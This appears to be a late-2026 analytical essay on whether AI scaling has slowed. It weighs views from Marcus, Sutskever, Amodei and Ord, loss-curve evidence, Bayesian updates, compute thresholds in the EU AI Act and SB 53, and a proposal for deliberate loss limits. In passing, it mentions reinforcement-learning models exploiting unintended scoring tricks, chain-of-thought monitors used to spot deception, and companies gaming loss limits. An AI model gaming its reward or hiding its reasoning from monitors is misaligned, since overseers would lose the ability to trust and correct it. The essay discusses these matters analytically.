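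In *The most underreported and important story in AI right now*, Marcus (2025) argued that pure scaling had failed to produce artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI with the breadth of human intelligence. He expected extra reasoning time to help mostly in mathematics and coding, where developers can generate large amounts of verified training data. He later told Communications of the ACM that his 2022 essay was about why scaling wouldn't lead to AGI. That claim is weaker than the essay's title, because models could improve for decades without becoming AGI.

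Ilya Sutskever's view carries extra weight because he was a leading proponent of scaling. In November 2024 he told Reuters that gains from larger pretraining had plateaued. "The 2010s were the age of scaling", he added, in a remark that *Is AI progress slowing down?* quotes. A year later, in an interview with the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel, *We're moving from the age of scaling to the age of research*, he dated the age of scaling to 2020–2025 and called most of the 2010s an age of research. The slogan is loose, but he made a more careful argument in the interview:

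- Companies liked pretraining because they knew that more data and compute would give a better model. But the data will run out.
- A hundred times more scale would make a difference, but it would not transform everything.
- Models generalize far worse than people. A model can pass hard tests, yet fix one bug by adding a second, then fix the second by bringing back the first.
- Further progress therefore depends on new ideas.

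Sutskever suspects that companies choose reinforcement learning tasks that resemble the tests they want to do well on. He compares a model trained this way to a student who practices competitive programming for 10,000 hours and wins contests, but has a worse career than a talented student who practices for 100 hours.

His example of a better method is a value function, which estimates partway through a task how well it is going. In the simplest form of reinforcement learning, a model learns nothing from a long attempt until a program scores the result. With a value function, it could learn after a thousand steps that it had gone wrong. He grants that developers could get the same results without one, but more slowly. That makes it an efficiency gain, like those that have accompanied scaling all along.

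Sara Hooker, a machine learning researcher, asked whether bigger is always better in *On the Limitations of Compute Thresholds as a Governance Strategy* (2024). Hooker later argued in *On the Slow Death of Scaling* that the link between compute and performance is uncertain and changing quickly. According to Dubach's summary in *The Most Expensive Assumption in AI* (2026), Hooker's view is that scaling laws reliably predict only pretraining loss, not performance on tasks. Hooker points out that Llama-3 8B outperforms Falcon 180B, and that Aya 23 8B outperforms BLOOM 176B despite having 4.5% as many parameters.

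These examples show that the number of parameters is a poor guide to ability. They are weaker evidence that compute is a poor guide, because the small models are newer and used better training methods, and Llama-3 8B also trained on an unusually large amount of text. Comparing models of different sizes within one family is a fairer test, and there the larger models still perform better. For example, Llama 3.1-405B is far better than Llama 3.1-8B.

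### The case for continued scaling

Dario Amodei argues mainly from the length of the trend. In *Policy on the AI Exponential* (2026), he writes that scaling laws have more than a decade of evidence behind them. If they hold for another year or two, he thinks the likely result is "a country of geniuses in a datacenter". He says these laws predict an exponential increase in general cognitive capabilities as computing power grows. In the 2020 paper he links to, however, Kaplan and colleagues fitted a power law to loss and did not measure general capability, so Amodei needs a further premise connecting the two.

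Jakub Pachocki holds that other techniques mostly harness the intelligence that pretraining creates. If he is right, a falling loss is the best sign of progress, and reinforcement learning is a way to use what a model already has. But OpenAI's GPT-4o and o3 had nearly the same loss and very different capability scores, which is awkward for this view. Lorica credits much of the difference to reinforcement learning. Pachocki could answer that GPT-4o contained a lot of intelligence that nobody had yet harnessed. That may be true, but then loss alone can't predict what a finished model will do.

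Sam Altman has offered forecasts more often than arguments. In 2024 he called the path to AGI "basically clear". He replied to Marcus's 2022 essay with "Give me the confidence of a mediocre deep learning skeptic."

### Whether reinforcement learning counts as scaling

Proponents see reinforcement learning and inference compute as further inputs to scale. Sutskever said of reinforcement learning, "I wouldn't even call it scaling", because he doubts that it is the most productive use of the compute. The dispute is partly about what "scaling" means and partly about whether putting more compute into the same method keeps producing predictable gains at a price that companies can pay.

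Toby Ord has done the most to put numbers on this. Ord, in *How Well Does Reinforcement Learning Scale?*, starts from two charts that OpenAI published with o1. Each plots accuracy on AIME, a mathematics competition, against compute on a logarithmic axis, and each shows a fairly straight line. So the gains were predictable. But the line for inference compute is twice as steep:

- A hundred times the inference compute raised accuracy from about 20% to 80%.
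- A hundred times the reinforcement learning compute raised it from about 33% to 66%. At that rate, going from 20% to 80% takes 10,000 times as much.

Multiplying reinforcement learning compute by k therefore improves results about as much as letting the model write √k times as many tokens. A later comparison fits this rule. OpenAI used about ten times as much reinforcement learning on o3 as on o1, and o3 matched o1's results with about a third of the tokens.

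To compare this with pretraining, Ord uses two earlier estimates that increasing training compute 100 times is equivalent to increasing inference compute about 1,000 times. By the square-root rule, a step like the one from GPT-3 to GPT-4 would then require a million times the reinforcement learning compute. Ord calculates that, for Grok 4, xAI would have to replace each of its 200,000 chips with five data centers as large as the one that housed them all.

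Scaling up early reinforcement learning still gave good returns for little extra total compute because it started so small. If reinforcement learning uses a fraction r of the pretraining compute, using ten times as much multiplies the total training compute by (1 + 10r)/(1 + r).

| Reinforcement learning as a share of pretraining compute | Increase in total training compute from ten times more reinforcement learning |
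|---|---|
| 1% | 1.1 times |
| 10% | 1.8 times |
| 100% | 5.5 times |
| 1,000% | 9.2 times |

A chart from xAI suggests that Grok 4 had reached 100% by July 2025, and Ord thought the other leading companies were not far behind. In the original October 2025 essay, *How well does RL scale*, he expected perhaps one more jump beyond GPT-5 before cheap gains ended, while the November preprint allows for "another jump or two". After that, most gains would have to come from longer reasoning.

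The arithmetic is correct, but it rests on little data. Ord also finds this slope for inference in an Anthropic model and on another benchmark, but the only training curves for reinforcement learning come from OpenAI's models on AIME. One of the two estimates that connect inference to training comes from a study of board games. If 100 times the training compute is worth only 100 times the inference compute, the required increase in reinforcement learning compute falls from a factor of a million to a factor of 10,000.

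The usual reply is that no company has to scale this method a millionfold, because each has a strong incentive to find one that lets models learn more from each attempt. Ord's slopes are for a fixed method, and a value function or something similar could change them. This is a fair objection to the forecast, but anyone who makes it partly concedes Sutskever's point that progress would depend on research.

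A second problem for Ord's argument is that pretraining recovered. His October essay ended by suggesting that we may have lost the ability to turn more compute into more intelligence. That assumed growth in pretraining had stalled, but Cotra, Denain and Cunningham found that OpenAI's pretraining loss began falling much faster in early 2026. Better methods, rather than more compute, may explain much of the fall, so it doesn't fully refute him.

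### Predictions and results

Predictions with dates are easier to judge than arguments. The predictions from Musk and Altman below are as Marcus quoted or described them, except for Altman's remark about Orion, which The Information reported.

| Speaker and date | Prediction or claim | Result by December 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Altman, 2021 | Within a few years, computers that "can think" will read legal documents and give medical advice | Chatbots do both, not always reliably; "can think" is uncheckable |
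| Marcus, March 2022 | Deep learning may already be approaching diminishing returns | Much too early as a sign of a wall |
| Marcus, 2023 | OpenAI will not keep its lead, and price wars will make profits hard to earn | Largely right |
| Musk, 2024 | AI will be smarter than any one human by about the end of 2025 | Wrong |
| Altman, May 2024 | Orion will likely be significantly better than GPT-4 | Better, but by less than many at OpenAI had hoped |
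| Sutskever, November 2024 | Gains from larger pretraining have plateaued | A fair description of OpenAI then, but not a lasting limit |
| Marcus, 2024 | Methods that need checkable answers will help mathematics more than other fields | Right so far |
| Marcus, February 2025 | A major financial correction, possibly soon | Share prices fell sharply in late 2026, but funding has not collapsed |
| Ord, October 2025 | Perhaps one more jump from reinforcement learning, then no more cheap gains | Unclear, because companies don't publish the compute |
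| Sutskever, November 2025 | A hundred times more scale would not transform everything | Untested |
| Amodei, June 2026 | One or two more years of scaling will likely bring "powerful AI" | Not due until 2027 or 2028 |

Marcus's record is better on business than on technology. In *The great Generative AI unraveling*, Marcus (2026) concedes that high valuations lasted much longer than he expected. In the same post, six days before Anthropic went public, he wrote that the company would be lucky to get a valuation of $1.5 trillion. The offering price implied almost exactly that, though the shares closed 17% higher on the first day, according to the Associated Press.

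The clearest surprise came in mathematics. *No, AI Doesn't Mean the End of Mathematics*, an essay from the second half of 2026, described AI models as "nowhere near as capable as experienced academic mathematicians". In September, OpenAI published a proof that the Navier–Stokes equations of fluid flow can produce infinite speeds under a smooth outside force. About 10,000 AI agents found it in 88 hours, according to Live Science, or roughly a century of work for a single agent. On November 20, Levent Alpöge of Anthropic released a proof of the Riemann hypothesis, found with Claude.

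Even close observers had not expected the second result so soon. In *The stochastic parrots have apparently proved the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026), Aaronson recalls that someone at dinner the night before asked whether such a proof was still several years away. Forecasters had put the date at 2035 only a week earlier, according to a remark by Eliezer Yudkowsky in Mowshowitz's *Claude and Levent Alpöge Prove the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026).

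Marcus (2026), in *Levent Alpöge has solved the Riemann Hypothesis with the help of Claude!*, called the result "genuinely amazing" but gave three reasons not to generalize from it. Alpöge, an exceptional mathematician, guided the work over months. The system relied on Lean, a language for writing proofs that a computer can check, and on a library of over two million lines of formal mathematics. Few other fields have answers that a computer can check so strictly. Marcus compared the proof to Deep Blue's 1997 chess victory over Garry Kasparov, which led to little else.

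The third reason is the best. In METR's tests, models also did much worse when a task called for judgment. The reliance on Lean partly supports Marcus's long-standing call for hybrid systems, which Belle and Marcus develop at length in *The Future Is Neuro-Symbolic*. But Lean mainly checked the argument, and a neural network did much of the work of finding it. The comparison with Deep Blue is weak because Deep Blue could only play chess, whereas Claude also writes software and answers medical questions.

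In *AI's Riemann "proof" is an empty triumph*, De Toffoli and Duede object that a real proof should give people insight. That is a reasonable view of what mathematics is for, but it has no bearing on whether AI capability has leveled off.

Several of the skeptics' claims still hold up. Pretraining alone was not enough, since every leading model now also relies on reinforcement learning. Some proponents had believed otherwise. In 2022 Nando de Freitas, then at DeepMind, declared "The Game is Over!" and said the remaining work was to make models bigger, safer and more efficient. Scaling laws are still only observations, and progress still comes most easily where a computer can check the answer. But the claims that deep learning had hit a wall in 2022 and that it can only recombine familiar examples have not held up.

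### What the speakers stand to gain

Executives at AI companies need investors to believe that larger models will be profitable, but Amodei's incentives are less simple. Two months before Anthropic sold shares to the public, Amodei (2026), in *We Must Pace the Frontier*, called for companies to slow down, and he told CBS News that exponential progress was a "warning sign". A slowdown could cost Anthropic revenue. But by giving this warning, Amodei also tells investors that the product is extraordinarily powerful, and a limit on every company can protect the current leaders.

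Nvidia gains from almost any form of scaling, since pretraining, reinforcement learning and inference all need chips. As Marcus points out, it has also financed some of its customers, so it has a stake in their success as well as their orders.

Investors can profit whether AI scaling continues or stalls. Those who own shares in AI companies want it to continue, while others bet against AI-related shares. In early 2026, Dubach reported that hedge funds' bets against utilities tied to AI were near a five-year high. An investor in companies that build products on AI models may even welcome a plateau, because it makes the models interchangeable and cheap.

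Skeptics have interests too. Sutskever's company, Safe Superintelligence, had raised $3 billion by November 2025, according to *Highlights from Ilya Sutskever's November 2025 interview* (2025). That is far less than its rivals have, so the company looks like a better investment if ideas matter more than compute. Hooker co-founded Adaption Labs, according to *Bigger models will no longer be performant*, and the founder of a small company has a similar reason to hope that scale matters less. Marcus has a newsletter, books and decades of advocacy for symbolic methods, which would make it hard for him to change his mind.

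Anonymous employees are harder to assess. Many own shares in their companies and so have a reason to keep bad news quiet, which makes their leaks of bad news more believable. But a source may be angry with a manager, or may know only one part of a large project.

Such interests are a reason to check a claim but not to reject it. Sutskever and Mark Chen both had something to gain from what they said. Sutskever said that pretraining had plateaued, and OpenAI's figures later showed that its loss had indeed been flat. Chen said that GPT-4.5 had performed as projected, which the same figures support only in part.

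### Which evidence deserves more weight

Public remarks are the weakest evidence, because they are easy to make and usually too vague to check. They count for more when they go against the speaker's interest. In late 2024 Satya Nadella, whose company was OpenAI's largest investor, said that scaling laws were "not physical laws" and that some skepticism was healthy.

Leaks come next. Their sources have often used the model they describe and may lose their jobs for talking. Later events supported much of what employees reported about Orion, but the employees mostly described disappointment, which depends on what they had hoped for.

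Spending shows what executives believe strongly enough to pay for, but they can be wrong, and they may spend only because their rivals do. Specific decisions are more informative than total budgets. For example, outsiders learned more about the value of GPT-4.5 from OpenAI's decision to withdraw it from the API than from the company's total spending on compute.

Securities filings are more reliable still, because shareholders can sue over false statements. Anthropic's filing is a firmer source for revenue than OpenAI's private statements to investors, which changed sharply within a month. But filings mostly cover money, so they can support or weaken the cost claim and rarely contain anything that would test the loss claim.

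The best evidence for the loss claim is technical data that a company would normally hide from its rivals. Pachocki acknowledged that OpenAI's loss figures give competitors a clearer picture of where the company stands, and Don't Worry About the Vase agrees that publishing them put OpenAI at a real disadvantage. The figures also include almost three unflattering years. But OpenAI chose to publish only after its loss had started falling again. A company whose loss is still flat has much less reason to publish, so published curves probably look better than unpublished ones.

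## Evidence that would tell a wall from a temporary slowdown

Even a complete set of published losses might not settle whether pretraining has hit a wall. A controlled experiment would change only the model's size, but a company's successive models differ in size, data and methods all at once, and any of these can change the loss.

### The ideal test

A developer would first fix a training recipe, meaning the model design, the data mix and the rule for choosing settings such as the learning rate. It would then train perhaps six small pilot models across a hundredfold range of compute and fit a scaling law to their losses. It would publish a forecast with an error range before starting two large runs, with 10 and 100 times the compute of the largest pilot.

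The developer would score every model on the same text, which would have to be newer than all the training data so that no model could have seen it. Ivanov took this precaution with the 19 open-weight models. The developer would also have to make the losses independent of the tokenizer, for example by dividing the total surprise by the number of bytes of text. In *OpenAI proposes "common limits" for training, but*, Davidmanheim (2026) attributes the large gap between OpenAI's and Anthropic's figures to their tokenizers, because Anthropic uses many more tokens per word.

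The table shows how to read the results.

| Verdict | Run at 10 times the largest pilot | Run at 100 times | Repeat after a search for faults |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unbroken law | Loss within the forecast range | Loss within the range | Not needed |
| Bend | Above the range | Lower loss than the smaller run, but further above the forecast | Same result |
| Wall | Above the range | No useful improvement on the smaller run | Same result |
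| Failed run | One or both runs above the range | One or both runs above the range | Loss returns to the forecast |

The largest run matters because the gaps between the actual results and the healthy forecast are small at first. On the invented curves used earlier, the gap at 10 times the largest pilot is 0.03 nats for a bend and 0.05 for a wall. At 100 times, it is 0.05 for a bend and 0.08 for a wall. The Marin team's forecasts for its larger runs were off by 0.018 nats on average, so a bend would barely stand out in the run at 10 times.

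Even clear evidence of a wall would apply only to the training recipe that was tested. Patel and Han (2026) point out in *Pretraining progress is mostly coming from data* that much research on model design has removed obstacles that appear only in large runs, such as unstable training and a lack of memory. A recipe that works well in small pilot runs can therefore fail at a larger size where a better recipe would still work.

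Small pilot runs can also lead a developer to pick the wrong recipe. *Do scale-dependent algorithms cut against a software intelligence explosion?* (Davidson, 2026) discusses methods that help little or even hurt at small scales but help a lot at large ones. In a hypothetical example, a mixture-of-experts design makes training 1.1 times as efficient at 10²⁰ FLOP and 4 times as efficient at 10²⁵. If the advantage grows steadily between those scales, it raises a scaling exponent of 0.15 to about 0.17. A developer that judged methods only by small runs might reject this design, then mistake the flatter curve of its chosen recipe for a limit of pretraining. To show that pretraining itself has hit a wall, the developer would have to get the same result with at least one very different recipe.

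Nobody has published such a test at the frontier. Marin's runs come closest, but they used only about a two-hundredth of GPT-4's estimated compute. The companies do make forecasts, and Kaplan says one use of loss is to forecast a model's strength after pretraining. But repeating a failed run as an experiment would be very expensive.

### Weaker tests, from most to least informative

A plot of loss against compute, which Raschka has asked OpenAI for, could show whether a company stopped scaling or kept scaling but stopped seeing gains. A plot of loss against date can't show this, partly because a new release may contain no new pretraining. AI Futures Project's *Making sense of OpenAI's models* describes most of the company's models as modifications of one another, in a family tree that OpenAI keeps secret.

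The plot can falsely show a wall if it mixes models trained with different recipes. Suppose an old model used 10²⁶ FLOP and reached a loss of 0.88, while a newer one used half as much and reached 0.80. A line through the two points would suggest that more compute makes models worse. Fitting a bent line adds another risk, because it has more adjustable parameters than a straight one and will nearly always fit better. A commenter raised this objection on *I'm confused by the change in the METR trend*, a LessWrong post about time horizons. A fairer check is to fit both lines to the older models and see which one better predicts the newer ones.

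**Recovery after a repair.** If a company fixes a known fault and its next run returns to the old curve with the same data and compute, the fault probably caused the slowdown. OpenAI's recovery in 2026 is weaker evidence because its methods and compute seem to have changed too. If a repair doesn't help, the company could easily conclude that no fault was to blame, when it may have fixed the wrong one.

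**Agreement across companies.** If several companies with different training methods stall at about the same amount of compute, they are more likely to share a limit than to have made separate mistakes. But they can also stall together because they all lack chips, or because reinforcement learning has become a better use of compute for all of them. Charts that pool the companies can also make a stall at the leading company look industry-wide, as happened with OpenAI's speed-up in 2024, according to nostalgebraist.

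**More data at a fixed size.** If training on fresh text lowers a model's loss while its size stays the same, a lack of text was holding it back. Outsiders can run this test on small models.

Patel and Han ran a broader version, combining public model recipes and public data sets from different years between 2019 and 2025, with up to 10¹⁹ FLOP per run. At that budget, the improvement in data over the whole period was worth 12 times as much compute, and the improvement in model recipes 3.7 times. The two gains hardly depended on each other, since adding them accounted for 88% of the variation in scores. Patel and Han compared the models on benchmarks instead of loss because the models had different training data, and a model can have a lower loss on a fixed test text because its training data resembles that text.

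They doubt that the result carries over fully to large models, which can learn more from messy text and may gain less from careful filtering. Small models also produce the false alarm in this test because they run out of capacity. By the Hoffmann formula, a model with 8 billion parameters reaches a loss of 1.95 on 15 trillion tokens and 1.91 on ten times as many, and no amount of text would bring it below 1.86. Its curve flattens because the model is small, and a larger model would still improve.

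**Funding for larger runs.** A company's willingness to pay for a larger training run is weak evidence that its executives, who see results that outsiders don't, expect the run to work. Fear of a rival could keep them paying even if scaling had hit a wall. Total spending can also grow while a company's largest run shrinks, as probably happened at OpenAI with GPT-5. Epoch AI noted at the time that data-center construction had continued, so larger runs could return quickly. This test therefore requires the cost of final runs, separate from total spending. Epoch AI has estimated that cost for several OpenAI models. For GPT-4.5, it used the cluster size, the length of the run and the hourly price of a chip, because it had better evidence on those than on the number of operations.

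### How far one disappointing model should move the odds

Bayes' rule gives a way to weigh such evidence. For some evidence D:

odds of a wall after D = odds before D × P(D | wall) / P(D | pause)

Here "wall" means that current pretraining methods can't lower the loss much further, and "pause" means that progress has slowed for a temporary reason. The probabilities below are guesses that start from even odds between the two.

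| Evidence | Probability if wall | Probability if pause | Odds of wall to pause | Probability of a wall |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None yet | – | – | 1 to 1 | 50% |
| A flagship model disappoints | 90% | 70% | 1.29 to 1 | 56% |
| Loss later falls rapidly | 5% | 40% | 0.16 to 1 | 14% |

The disappointing flagship raises the probability of a wall by only six percentage points, because it was likely under either a wall or a pause. During a pause, runs fail or companies keep them small, and the resulting models usually disappoint someone. Even GPT-4.5, whose benchmark scores were roughly on trend, disappointed many people. Someone who ignored the flagship and updated only on the fall in loss would have ended at 11% instead of 14%.

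Raising the probability of a wall from 50% to 90% would take nine such disappointments, all independent. The disappointments of 2024 and 2025 were not independent, since the companies faced many of the same shortages and incentives. One well-run ideal test could raise the probability as much. If a large run that seems sound has a 95% chance of missing its forecast at a wall, and a 10% chance during a pause because of an undetected fault, a miss raises the probability of a wall from 50% to 90%.

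The rapid fall in loss is much stronger evidence than the flagship, but the final probability depends heavily on the 5% chance we gave to a new method getting past the wall in time. If that chance were 20%, the final probability would be 39%.

A bend is also much harder to rule out than a wall, because better methods can hide it. If there is a bend, a rapid fall might have a 30% chance. If we replace "wall" with "bend" and keep the other numbers, the two observations together lower the probability of a bend from 50% to 49%. OpenAI's recovery should therefore have changed the minds of people who believed in a wall but hardly affected those who believed in a bend.

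### What researchers asked for and what they got

After OpenAI's disclosure, Ajeya Cotra of METR hoped that other companies would publish their losses too. Don't Worry About the Vase called on Anthropic and Google to do so. It preferred figures that outsiders could compare across models, but considered trends within one company useful enough to start with. Anthropic published its curve four days later. Google's curve would be especially helpful because Google reportedly gained from larger pretraining during the years when OpenAI's loss was flat.

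The most important missing evidence is how much compute each model used. Anthropic has given only an upper limit of 10²⁶ FLOP for most of its 2026 models. 机器之心 reports a post by Anthropic's chief architect, Sam McCandlish, saying that these include models that advanced the frontier and that many used far less. The limit is informative about efficiency, but it isn't enough to plot any model's loss against its compute, because two models below the limit could differ tenfold in compute.

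A company could supply the data for the plot without revealing its compute budgets. The slope of a scaling law depends only on ratios, so the company would only need to give each run's compute as a multiple of the smallest run's and mark which runs shared a training recipe. Rivals would still learn how well the company's recipe scales, which is probably reason enough for it to refuse.

Davidson also wants companies to publish their measurements of algorithmic progress, so that outsiders can judge whether AI research could keep speeding itself up without more compute. But Kahn (2026) reports in *OpenAI chief scientist thinks ‘perplexity’ might be the key* that Anthropic did not let METR publish the company's assessment of its progress on fundamental algorithms, as distinct from better training methods. Without that assessment, readers of METR's report can't tell how much of Anthropic's speed-up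 might carry over to pretraining.

Comparable losses should be easier to get. Larsen, Lifland and Westover (2026), in *Analysis of limiting pre-training perplexity as a pacing proposal*, think a third party could fairly easily build one test set for all the leading companies. They also warn that a company can make a capable model score badly, for instance by switching to a different training objective or an odd tokenizer. Companies have little reason to do that today, but they would if the industry adopted the limits on loss that Pachocki proposes. Honest compliance would flatten the curves too, so a plateau after such an agreement would be very poor evidence of a wall.

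### Forecasts and wagers

The RAND Forecasting Initiative's question about a training run of 10²⁷ FLOP has a precise threshold but is hard to score. It also covers only whether the run takes place, so the answer won't show whether the model improved as expected.

Epoch AI predicted in September 2025 that GPT-6 would probably use more training compute than GPT-4.5. OpenAI has since released several GPT-6 models, but outsiders can't check the prediction without compute figures. Even with the figures, people could disagree about what to count. Epoch AI gives the example of a large model that generates training text for a smaller one. The compute used to train the large model could arguably be included in the smaller one's total or left out.

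Pachocki expects transformative abilities at a loss between 0.70 and 0.68, but a bet on this would be hard to settle. OpenAI could publish the loss, but people could disagree about whether the abilities are "transformative". A clearer bet would be that OpenAI reports a base model with a loss of 0.70 or lower, on the same held-out code, by the end of 2027. The parties would have to agree in advance to cancel the bet if OpenAI changes the test text or tokenizer, stops publishing, or accepts a limit above 0.70.

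That wager would test whether the loss keeps falling, but better methods could lower the loss even if scaling itself had stopped helping. A bet on a wall or a bend has to specify a recipe, a registered forecast and a margin. For example, one side could bet that a run with at least 100 times the compute of the largest pilot will miss its forecast by more than 0.04 nats, and will miss again after a search for faults. Runs from an open project such as Marin could settle such a bet, though only at sizes far below the frontier.

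## What a slowdown would mean for AI risk and governance

Governments have to decide how to regulate AI before anyone runs a decisive test of scaling. *Trust but Verify* (2026), GovAI's report on California's frontier AI law, describes how acting too early can lock in rules that don't work, while acting too late can leave society exposed. A slowdown seems to help by giving everyone more time, but how much time depends on whether only pretraining has slowed, all AI progress has slowed, or people merely think it has.

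### If only pretraining slows

From 2023 to 2025, the loss of OpenAI's models hardly moved, yet the models kept improving through reinforcement learning. A flat loss curve is therefore a reason to expect very powerful AI somewhat later, but not much later. Ivanov's estimate from open-weight models suggests that freezing the loss would at most about halve the pace of progress.

The number of companies near the frontier could rise or fall. CFG expected larger gaps between companies, because OpenAI closely guarded the methods behind its first reasoning model. But the Chinese company DeepSeek released its own reasoning model, R1, about four months after OpenAI's, so secrecy gave OpenAI only a short lead. A pause in pretraining growth also makes the leaders' base models easier to match. A training run of 10²⁶ FLOP takes about 32,000 H100s for 90 days. At $2 per chip-hour, that costs about $140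 million, which many companies and governments could afford.

Safety researchers get little extra time in this case, and their work changes. In reinforcement learning, a model learns whatever the scoring program rewards, including unintended tricks. But reasoning models also write out their working, which CFG saw as a chance to look for deception, provided that the text faithfully reflects how the model reaches its answers.

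### If all progress slows

A general slowdown would change timelines much more. If companies froze their budgets while methods and chips kept improving, progress would be about 40% slower on the assumptions used earlier. An ability expected in three years would then arrive in five.

During a slowdown, more companies would probably reach the frontier, because copying known methods costs less than discovering new ones. Meta and others caught up this way by 2024, while the leading company was improving slowly. Having more companies at the frontier makes it less likely that one gains overwhelming power, but it also makes any safety agreement harder to reach, since more companies have to sign it and the least careful one can undo it.

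Safety research would gain the most from a slowdown. Researchers could study the same generation of models for years and build monitoring tools before the next one arrived. The gain would be smaller if a funding collapse caused the slowdown, because companies would probably cut their safety teams too. Some problems may appear only in stronger models, and researchers can't study those in advance.

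### If the slowdown is a false alarm

A mistaken belief that progress has slowed leaves people less prepared for powerful AI without delaying its arrival. METR's time horizons have recently doubled every 3.6 months. At that rate, a government that waits a year will face models that can complete tasks about ten times as long.

Two White House officials were reassured by the state of AI after GPT-5's release in August 2025. David Sacks, then the administration's lead adviser on AI, wrote on X that the "Doomer narratives" were wrong. He argued that the leading models had similar scores, whereas proponents of those narratives had predicted that one model would improve itself and leave the others behind. Sriram Krishnan, a senior policy adviser, called the idea of imminent AGI a harmful distraction, now effectively proven wrong.

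Sacks was right that the leading models were close together, but they could be close together whether the whole group was improving quickly or slowly. GPT-5's improvement was also ordinary for the time it took. The administration already opposed strict regulation, so the disappointment with GPT-5 probably gave the two men an argument for a position they held anyway. By November 2026, AI companies had agreed in a White House accord to establish safety standards, according to a post by Altman that Don't Worry About the Vase quotes.

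A mistaken claim that scaling has hit a wall misleads outsiders more than AI companies. OpenAI's loss began to fall quickly around February 2026, but the public learned of it only in November. During those months, investors who believed such a claim might have stopped funding smaller developers, leaving fewer companies near the frontier. Safety researchers who believed it might have chosen projects that would take too long to be useful.

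### What compute thresholds miss

Some laws require special oversight of models trained with more than a set amount of compute. The EU AI Act presumes that a general-purpose model poses systemic risk if its training took more than 10²⁵ FLOP. The developer must then notify the European Commission, evaluate the model, reduce its risks, report serious incidents and protect the model from theft. These duties have applied since August 2025, and the Commission gained the power to enforce them a year later. California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, defines a frontier model as one trained with more than 10²⁶ FLOP. New York and Illinois have also enacted frontier AI laws, according to AEI's *Regulating the Frontier* (2026).

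Compute is a convenient measure because a company can calculate it before training begins. Both laws count the compute used in post-training as well as pretraining, but reinforcement learning can add a lot of capability with comparatively little compute, and better methods reduce the compute needed at every stage. The table applies both thresholds to models from 2023 to 2025, using Epoch AI's compute estimates and index scores.

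| Model | Training compute (FLOP) | Index score | Above 10²⁵ | Above 10²⁶ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | 2.1 × 10²⁵ | 126 | Yes | No |
| Qwen2.5-72B | 7.9 × 10²⁴ | 129 | No | No |
| Grok 3 | 4.6 × 10²⁶ | 139 | Yes | Yes |
| o3 | probably under 6.3 × 10²⁵ | 147 | Very likely | Probably not |

California's threshold of 10²⁶ FLOP would have covered Grok 3 but probably not o3, which scored eight points higher. In 2026, most of Anthropic's new models were below the threshold, including some that advanced the frontier. California's SB 53 requires a public report on each new model above the threshold, so it doesn't require one for those models, although Anthropic publishes such reports anyway.

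Fixed compute thresholds catch fewer capable models when training runs stop growing. Better methods let developers train more capable models below a threshold, while larger compute budgets push new models above it. If budgets stall, only the first effect remains. With training efficiency improving fourfold a year, a model that takes 10²⁶ FLOP to train today would take only 1.6 × 10²⁴ in three years, which is below even the EU's threshold.

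Neither law's threshold counts inference compute, the compute used to answer customers, although using more of it can greatly improve a model's results with no change in training compute. CFG asked whether the EU should add a measure of it. Such a measure would be hard to apply to models whose weights (learned parameters) are public, because the developer doesn't control how long other people run them.

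Regulators can adjust these rules. The Commission can change its threshold or designate a model that falls below it, and from 2027 California's Department of Technology must recommend each year whether to update the state's definitions. SB 53 did not cover a hack involving OpenAI, which State Senator Scott Wiener called a mistake, according to Pho (2026), in *California’s first AI safety law didn’t cover the first rogue AI hacks*.

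Low compute requirements for training are a bigger problem for international agreements. The AI Futures Project's Plan A would make discoveries about training methods public, on the assumption that inspectors could monitor every cluster large enough to use them. backslashN argues that Anthropic's disclosure undermines this assumption, since unmonitored clusters may soon be large enough to train dangerous models. Another commenter in the same thread concludes that secret projects would be easier than assumed in Plan A, so a pause could not last as long.

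Vladimir Nesov suggests that the most dangerous abilities may still need more compute. He guesses that Claude Fable 5 took 3 × 10²⁶ FLOP and that newer methods are three times as efficient. If both guesses are right, a model that strong would still need 10²⁶ FLOP, but another threefold gain in efficiency would lower that to about 3 × 10²⁵.

### Ord on inference and governance

In a 2025 essay on inference scaling and AI governance, Toby Ord argues that the effects of inference scaling depend on how companies use the extra compute. If they use it mainly to answer customers, the first models that match human experts might cost more to run than the experts' salaries, so they would spread slowly. Stolen or openly published weights would matter less, because few people could afford to run them at full strength. Companies could also spread their chips across many smaller data centers. Regulators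 could no longer infer a system's abilities from its training compute, which would undermine rules based on training-compute thresholds.

If companies instead use inference inside the lab to train better models, the effects are less clear. A company could let a model think for a long time about each problem, train a second model to reach the same answers quickly, and repeat the process with the second model. DeepMind's AlphaGo Zero improved at Go in a similar way. Ord thinks this could simply restore the old pace of pretraining or become a form of recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems build ever better successors. If it became recursive self-improvement, the public might not see the progress until it was far along.

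Some of the benefits Ord describes may be brief. If the price of a given result keeps falling 13-fold a year, an answer that costs 100 times too much today will be affordable in less than two years. Thresholds are also less certain to collapse than the essay suggests. Lennart Heim and Leonie Koessler argued in 2024 that regulators should use training compute only as a first filter, to identify models that deserve a closer look. Such a filter can be useful even if it ranks some models wrongly, but it fails if it misses the models that most need attention, as California's may already do.

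### Unused compute and the jump after a pause

A pause in large training runs may lead to a jump in capability when it ends. Suppose companies stop training larger models for two years but keep buying chips and improving methods. If affordable training compute grows fivefold a year and methods become four times as efficient each year, the next run can use 25 times the compute with methods 16 times as efficient, which is equivalent to 400 times the compute. Under the Hoffmann exponent, such a run would remove 59% of the remaining reducible loss in one step. The new model would be about as good as if the pause had never happened.

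The jump is smaller if the pause also slows research. If methods improve only twofold a year during the pause, the next run is equivalent to one with 100 times the compute. Once normal growth resumes, the company stays about five and a half months behind its old trend.

OpenAI may have gone through something like this without planning it. If gw is right, the rapid fall in loss that Cotra and Denain found in 2026 came from a backlog of research and chips. AI-assisted research could also explain part of the fall, so OpenAI's case is only a possible precedent.

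Larsen and colleagues point out that almost every proposal for slowing AI lets something accumulate unused. Under a limit on loss, unused methods accumulate, and a company could suddenly apply them if it broke the agreement, or rivals could steal them. They argue that this buildup makes a pause harmful only if the later speed-up does more damage than the extra time does good. Companies might also lift the limit gradually or never lift it. Even so, a sudden jump would deprive safety researchers of the chance to learn from intermediate models.

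### Limiting loss on purpose

Pachocki published OpenAI's loss curve partly to propose a deliberate plateau. He expects lower losses to bring new abilities and to make the main methods of checking models less reliable. In the passage Davidmanheim quotes, Pachocki proposes that companies agree on "common limits" based on loss and other measurements. They would not cross a limit until their ability to understand and monitor AI reached a specific milestone. His example of a milestone is a successor to chain-of-thought monitors, which read a model's written reasoning for signs of misbehavior.

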